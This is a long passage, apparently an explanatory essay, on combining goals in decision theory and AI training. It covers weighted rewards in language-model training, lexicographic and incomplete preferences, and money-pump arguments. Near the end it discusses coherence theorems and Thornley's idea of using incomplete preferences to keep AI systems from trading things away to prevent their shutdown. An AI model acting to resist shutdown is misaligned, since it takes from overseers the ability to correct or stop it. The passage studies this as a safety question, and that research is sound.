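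Penalties for variance have the same problem, although they look like ordinary risk aversion. If an agent values a gamble at its average minus its variance, a certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 4 is worth 4, but an even chance of 0 or 4 is worth 2 − 4 = −2. By independence, the gamble's value should lie between 0 and 4. Bowling and colleagues discuss a small example in which the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1, and they suggest letting it remember the first reward. With that memory, a reward signal can make the low-variance policy the best one in the example, but it can't reproduce the agent's whole ranking of gambles.

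The instruction about returning poses a problem because a history doesn't record what was possible. If a robot walks through a door and never tries to go back, its history is the same whether or not the door locked behind it.

Engineers can still train agents for some of these goals without reducing them to one fixed reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that if a smooth formula combines the average scores, a program can calculate which small changes in behaviour would raise the result. If the formula multiplies the averages, an agent that scores 8 for cleaning and 2 for cooking gains 8 from an extra point of cooking but only 2 from an extra point of cleaning. Training would therefore give cooking four times the weight of cleaning at first, then adjust the weights as the scores changed.

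### Combining rewards for language models

Companies train language models towards several goals at once, such as giving correct, helpful, safe and short answers. The model writes answers, and automatic checks score them, often together with reward models, which are programs trained to predict people's ratings. The company then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes a weighted sum of the scores as the dominant approach. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi k1.5, for example, added a reward based on length to its other rewards, with an explicit weight. The same paper lists several weaknesses of weighted sums, including sensitivity to the scale of each score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes preventing one reward from dominating the rest as a common difficulty with such sums.

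Even a single score can contain a hidden weighted sum. *STAGE* (2026) includes two ways of scoring answers on 15 criteria. In one, an automatic scorer considers all the criteria together and gives one mark from 1 to 5. In the other, it scores each criterion separately and the training program averages the 15 scores, so only this method makes the exchange rates between the criteria explicit.

Researchers have also looked for ways to let users choose the weights after training, as Vamplew and colleagues wanted. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes training one model per goal and blending them, or training a single model that takes the weights as an input. Blending can go wrong if the goals call for different plans. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat that wants either a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece, or the big piece and a small pink one. Each goal has a good route,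 but averaging the two routes could take the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a training program should add rewards before or after rescaling them. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. The program adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues instead rescaled each reward separately and then added the results. The table shows what happens to the better of two answers when there are two yes-or-no rewards and the other answer earns neither.

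| Better answer earns | Training signal if added first | Training signal if rescaled first |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both rewards | 0.71 | **1.41** |

If the rewards are added before they are rescaled, the model gets no extra encouragement for earning both rather than just one. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, rescaling first led to higher scores on both. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems with a limit on answer length. Rescaling first raised accuracy on a hard school competition by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and more of the answers stayed short.

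This is good evidence for keeping rewards separate until after rescaling, but it doesn't count against a common scale, because both methods end with a single number. Rescaling also changes the exchange rate between the goals. In the tool experiment, the reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for format was 0 or 1. Suppose one of two answers is perfectly correct but badly formatted, and the other is completely wrong but well formatted. Adding the rewards first gives totals of 3 and −2. Rescaling first makes the gap between the answers the same size for each reward, so they tie. The car buyer's scores had the same problem, since a $200 difference in price counted as much as the whole range of performance. Larger groups of answers should make such extreme cases rarer.

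Liu and colleagues found that changing the goals' weights did not always change which goals the model optimized for. If one goal was much easier than the others, the model often optimized for it whatever its weight. Counting the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better. For example, a bonus for short answers might apply only if the answer is correct. A short wrong answer then gets no reward. A weighted sum could ensure this only by also removing the bonus for short correct answers.

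## What if some goals cannot be put on one scale?

The nurse could name a chance of the operation that was exactly as good as the visit, and an agent that meets the four axioms can always do this. An agent that gives one goal absolute priority can't, because no gain in any other goal makes up for the slightest loss of that one. It can rank every pair of options, but it breaks the continuity axiom. An agent may also break the completeness axiom by having no view about which of two options is better.

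### Absolute priority

Suppose a ferry company always takes the route with the lowest chance of an accident and considers travel time only to break ties.

| Route | Accidents per million trips | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1.0 | 90 |
| Channel | 1.8 | 60 |
| Open sea | 2.6 | 30 |

The company takes the coastal route and would do so even if the trip took a week. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

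Scores of 3, 2 and 1 are enough to rank these three routes. But in 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out that no utility function can represent lexicographic preferences over every combination of two goods that vary continuously. At each level of safety, such a function would give a fast trip a higher utility than a slow one, leaving a gap between the two on the number line. The gaps for different levels of safety couldn't overlap, because a slow trip at a higher level beats a fast trip at a lower one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have its own fraction. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

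In the same year, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet every axiom except continuity acts as if each outcome had a list of utilities, in order of priority, instead of a single number. The agent averages each entry separately and compares the first averages, moving down the list only if they are tied. Adding five times the first utility to the second changes no decision, because the agent compares two options on the second only when their first averages are tied, and then both gain the same amount.

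Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough if one outcome is so unsafe that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one, and if continuity holds among the safe lotteries. A safe outcome then has the utilities (0, v), where v is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has (−1, 0). The average of a lottery's first entry is minus the chance of the unsafe outcome.

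They then extend this to memoryless preferences over sequences of steps. If a safe step has a reward r and a multiplier γ, and the future after it has the utilities (a, b), the two together have

(a, (1 + a)r + γb).

Here 1 + a is the chance that the future is safe. Suppose a ferry earns 10 for the first leg of a trip and another 20 if it completes the second leg safely, which has a 90% chance of happening. The second leg has the utilities (−0.1, 18). If γ is 1, the whole trip has the utilities (−0.1, 27), where 27 is 90% of the 30 the ferry would earn by arriving.

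Planning for an agent with a priority list is simpler than planning for the driverless taxi, which sometimes did best by tossing a coin between plans. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such an agent has a policy that is best from every starting point without randomising, if the number of situations is finite and the multipliers are below 1. This is because a priority list, unlike the taxi's limit on near misses, doesn't break independence.

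However, when outcomes are risky, absolute priority means that the lower goal almost never counts. Two real routes will hardly ever have exactly the same chance of an accident, so travel time will hardly ever matter. If the company could also keep the ferry in the harbour, it would always do so. Shakerinava and colleagues give an example in which an agent on a small map goes for the larger reward when both directions are equally safe, but the tie exists only because the map was designed that way. They accept that goals that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. Ties are more likely when the top goal is all or nothing. For example, someone who puts keeping promises first can choose the cheapest of several plans that are certain to keep them.

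The company could relax its rule by treating accident rates within one in a million of each other as equal. It would then prefer the open sea to the channel, and the channel to the coast, because the first route in each pair is faster and about as safe. But it would also prefer the coast to the open sea, because the coast is safer by more than one in a million, so its preferences would be circular.

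Giving accidents a large but finite weight avoids this. If the company counts an accident as equivalent to 40 million minutes of travel, or about 76 years, it ranks the three routes exactly as it would under absolute priority. Suppose a fourth route takes 30 minutes and has 1.0001 accidents per million trips. To prefer the coast to this route, the company would have to count an accident as more than 600 billion minutes, or over a million years. Most people who say that safety comes first would probably take the fourth route, which implies that the weight they give accidents is finite.

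### When a small improvement makes no difference

A graduate has two job offers. Job A is more interesting, and job B is near her family. After weeks of thought she prefers neither. We can test whether she likes them equally by adding $500 to job A's salary. If she did, any improvement to A would make her prefer it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes this test in *There are no coherence theorems*, an online essay from 2023. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an extra bill. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. If $500 makes no difference to the graduate, then she doesn't prefer A or B, and she doesn't like them equally either. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they disagree about how to explain such cases.

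Joseph Raz held that the options are incomparable. The graduate can take job A for a good reason, such as her interest in the work, but this reason doesn't outweigh her reasons for taking B. Raz also thought that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. For example, someone who would put a price on a friend's company may not understand friendship.

Ruth Chang thinks that many such options can be compared, but that two options can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, and making Mozart slightly more creative wouldn't change this. But Mozart was clearly more creative than some terrible painter, and a series of small improvements could turn that painter into Michelangelo. If no small improvement can make two comparable artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must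 be comparable. The argument is open to doubt because many small steps can add up to a big change. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

John Broome thinks that the comparison is vague, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap. Suppose job A would clearly be worse than job B at a salary of $40,000 and clearly better at $90,000. There may be no exact salary at which it becomes better. Broome argues that if the edges of the unclear range are vague, then no salary within it makes the jobs definitely incomparable. His argument assumes that if it is definitely false that B is better than A, but not definitely false that A is better than B, then A is better. Critics reject this assumption because a person could be sure that B isn't better and still find it unclear whether A is better or the two are on a par.

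A single utility function doesn't fit the graduate's preferences on any of these views. If A and B had equal utilities, the extra $500 would be enough to make her prefer the job that offered it, and if they had unequal utilities, she would already prefer one of them. The views differ more in what she should do next. If Raz is right, thinking more about which job is better won't produce an answer, while on Broome's view she could try to make the comparison more precise.

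Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that it is circular to infer the graduate's preference from the job she takes. A utility function is meant to explain and predict choices, so inferring one from a single choice is useless unless it also predicts others. Suppose the graduate picks A over B today, and tomorrow picks B over the better-paid version of A. An observer who treats every choice as a preference will think that she prefers A to B, B to the better-paid A, and the better-paid A to A. She will look irrational, although she only had to choose between options she couldn't rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data companies use to align AI systems usually have this flaw, because people must pick one of two answers and can't say that the answers are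 incomparable.

Edmonds also gives the example of chess players, who judge positions by their pieces, their control of the centre and the time on the clock, and trade these off at rates that vary from position to position. But all three matter only because they affect the chance of winning, which can serve as a common scale, as offspring did for the small bird. Edmonds's other example, an agent that wants both income and love, is harder to answer because neither is obviously a means to some further goal.

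### Requiring every utility function to agree

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate or even convenient assumption (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that without it the utility function works in only one direction. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference.

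Many utility functions fit the same agent in this way, and together they fully describe its preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* that if an agent's preferences meet the standard axioms other than completeness, there is a set of utility functions that represents them. The agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. The proof requires a technical condition on the prizes, and McCarthy and colleagues show that the result can fail in infinitely complex settings.

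Suppose the graduate gives each job two scores from 0 to 10, one for the work (including the pay) and one for closeness to her family. She isn't sure how to weight them, but she thinks the weight on work should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Job C is a third offer.

| Job | Work | Family | Utility with a weight of 0.4 on work | Utility with a weight of 0.6 on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
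| A with $500 more | 8.1 | 4 | 5.64 | 6.46 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

She only has to check the two ends of the range, because utility changes in a straight line as the weight changes. Job C beats all the others at both ends. The better-paid version of A beats A at both ends, but neither version is ranked against B.

The same sums show how big an improvement would have to be. For job A to beat B at every weight, its work score x must satisfy

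0.4x + 0.6 × 4 > 6.4, so x > 10,

which no job can achieve on her scale. For B to beat A at every weight,

0.6x + 0.4 × 4 < 5.6, so x < 6.67.

The jobs are therefore unranked whenever A's work score is between 6.67 and 10. With a single weight of 0.5, she would like the jobs equally at a score of 8 and prefer one of them at any other score. A wider range of weights leaves more pairs unranked. If every weight from 0 to 1 were allowed, one job would beat another only if it were at least as good on both goals and better on one. Wald's admissibility compares risks in different states in the same way.

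An agent may be unsure of its probabilities as well as its utilities. In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed a theory that represents such an agent with a set of pairs, each containing one probability function and one utility function. The pairing can affect the decision. Suppose two doctors share a patient. One thinks the patient has a 15% chance of infection and considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. The other thinks the chance is 8% and considers a miss 19 times as bad. Their treatment thresholds are 10% and 5%, so both would treat the patient. But if we allowed every combination of their probabilities and utilities, we could match the 8% chance with the 10% threshold, and that combination would favor not treating, even though both doctors would treat.

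Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that removing completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms leads to a set of state-dependent utilities, but guarantees only that at least one of them can be split into a probability and a utility. Splitting all of them requires the stronger assumption that prizes have the same value in every state.

### A money pump for the graduate

Unranked options could also cost the graduate money. Suppose she has accepted job A and knows that a recruiter will make her two offers.

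1. The recruiter offers to swap job A for job B. She doesn't prefer A, so she may agree.
2. The recruiter offers to swap job B for job A at $500 less than the original salary. She doesn't prefer B to this either, so she may agree again.

She would then have lost $500 for nothing. But the recruiter can't count on this, because she might just as well keep B instead. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that she should refuse the first swap as a precaution, because it could lead to something worse than A and can't lead to anything she prefers to A.

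Gustafsson then describes a longer series of offers in which this precaution forces her to pay. She again starts with job A and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job A at $500 less | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Job A at $1,000 less | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Job B | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Job B at $500 less | Keeps job A at full pay |

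She reasons backwards from offer 4, where she could choose either way. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the worse version of B, and can't give her anything she prefers to B, so she would accept offer 3. At offer 2 she would in effect be choosing between job A at $1,000 less and job B, and again could go either way. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her $1,000 poorer, and can't give her anything she prefers to job A at $500 less. So she accepts offer 1 and loses $500, although she could have kept A at full pay by refusing every offer.

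Thornley answers that she can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In the short series, if she gives up A for B, she then refuses the worse version of A. In the long series, if she refuses job B at offer 3, she also refuses the worse version of B at offer 4, so she keeps A. Refusing offer 1 likewise rules out accepting offer 2. She can therefore refuse offer 1, knowing that she will end up with A or B at full pay.

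This policy never makes her choose an option she likes less than another she could still have. Suppose it ruled out option X, which is worse than something she turned down, and left only Y, which is worse than X. If her preferences are transitive, Y is also worse than what she turned down, so the policy would rule out Y too. Every remaining option would then be worse than the one she turned down, and she would have foreseen this and not turned it down. This assumes that she knows the offers in advance, since an unexpected pay cut could leave her with only options that the policy forbids.

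Gustafsson objects that a choice should depend only on what is still available. Once job A at full pay is gone, it is a sunk cost. A friend with the same preferences who had never been offered it could freely choose between B and the worse version of A, so it is unclear why the graduate should have to take B. However, dwelling on sunk costs is usually a mistake because it leads people to choose something they like less. This policy never does that, since it only settles choices that her preferences leave open. Its real drawback is that she has to remember what she has turned down, which someone with complete preferences doesn't need to do.

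Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against the graduate either. Even for agents with complete preferences, Gustafsson finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity, so the ferry company is hard to exploit, though it may be too cautious.

### Do coherence theorems require completeness?

Some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility because any other way of choosing is wasteful. Yudkowsky and alexei write in *Expected utility agent* that several famous theorems suggest that an agent that can't be viewed as maximising expected utility must be going in circles, making bad bets or otherwise harming itself. Supporters call these theorems coherence theorems.

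Thornley argues that no theorem supports this claim. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem start from axioms about preferences and don't mention exploitation. Dutch book theorems show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can be led to accept bets that together are certain to lose money, but these theorems restrict only the person's probabilities. Wald's complete class theorem does concern rules that are worse than others in every relevant respect, but it assumes completeness by scoring every result with a loss function.

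A commenter on the essay responded with a short theorem that formalizes the money pump against an agent with circular preferences. The theorem describes an agent by how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other. This rules out cycles, but the commenter acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move already assumes completeness. The commenter's main complaint was that a plain-English summary of a theorem always omits some assumptions. The commenter and the essayist ended up agreeing about the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made an error.

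Completeness therefore needs a separate argument. An AI system might still acquire complete preferences in some other way, such as through training with a single reward. Abel and colleagues note that a single reward can't express the view that two goals are incomparable. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites tests in which language models often broke von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but much less often when they reasoned for longer.

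Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems under control. If a system has no preference about when people shut it down, and small rewards don't change this, it has no reason to give anything up to prevent a shutdown. This plan requires the system's preferences to stay incomplete.

### Would an agent fill in the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They treat such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto, and give the example of two friends sharing a pizza.

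| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't agree on how anchovy compares with either. Suppose that on a third of evenings they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other two thirds they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. They could instead agree that John will never use his veto and David will use his only half the time. They would still eat anchovy on two thirds of evenings, but would have pepperoni instead of mushroom on the rest, so each would gain a third of a unit of utility on average.

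The agreement makes the pair act as if they had a more complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its ranking will tend to commit itself to filling them. They acknowledge that the argument assumes John and David expect the same offers, and think ahead when making the agreement but not when trading.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, another online essay from 2023, proposes a rule for agents that can always think ahead. The agent compares whole plans and may follow any acceptable plan, unless it earlier had another acceptable plan that it strictly preferred. The essay proves that such an agent never follows a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen, even under uncertainty. John and David could adopt their pizza agreement as part of such a plan without either of them changing his preferences about anchovy.

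But an agent that sticks to one plan may behave like an agent with complete preferences. The essay replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water. The essay also proves that when options appear that the agent had never considered, the number of options it can't compare with one another limits how much its behaviour fills in the gaps in its preferences. A commenter objected that under this rule the agent still faces the same problem, only earlier, when it picks its plan.

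The objection is partly right. If an agent can randomise, any plan that no other plan beats on every utility function also maximises some weighted sum of those functions, for the same geometrical reason that the doctor's admissible rules were Bayes rules. An observer who saw the graduate carry out one such plan could therefore always find weights to explain it. They would learn more by offering her the same two jobs many times, with small changes in pay. If she sometimes took A and sometimes took B, and an extra $500 for one job did not change how often she took it, no single set of weights would explain her choices.
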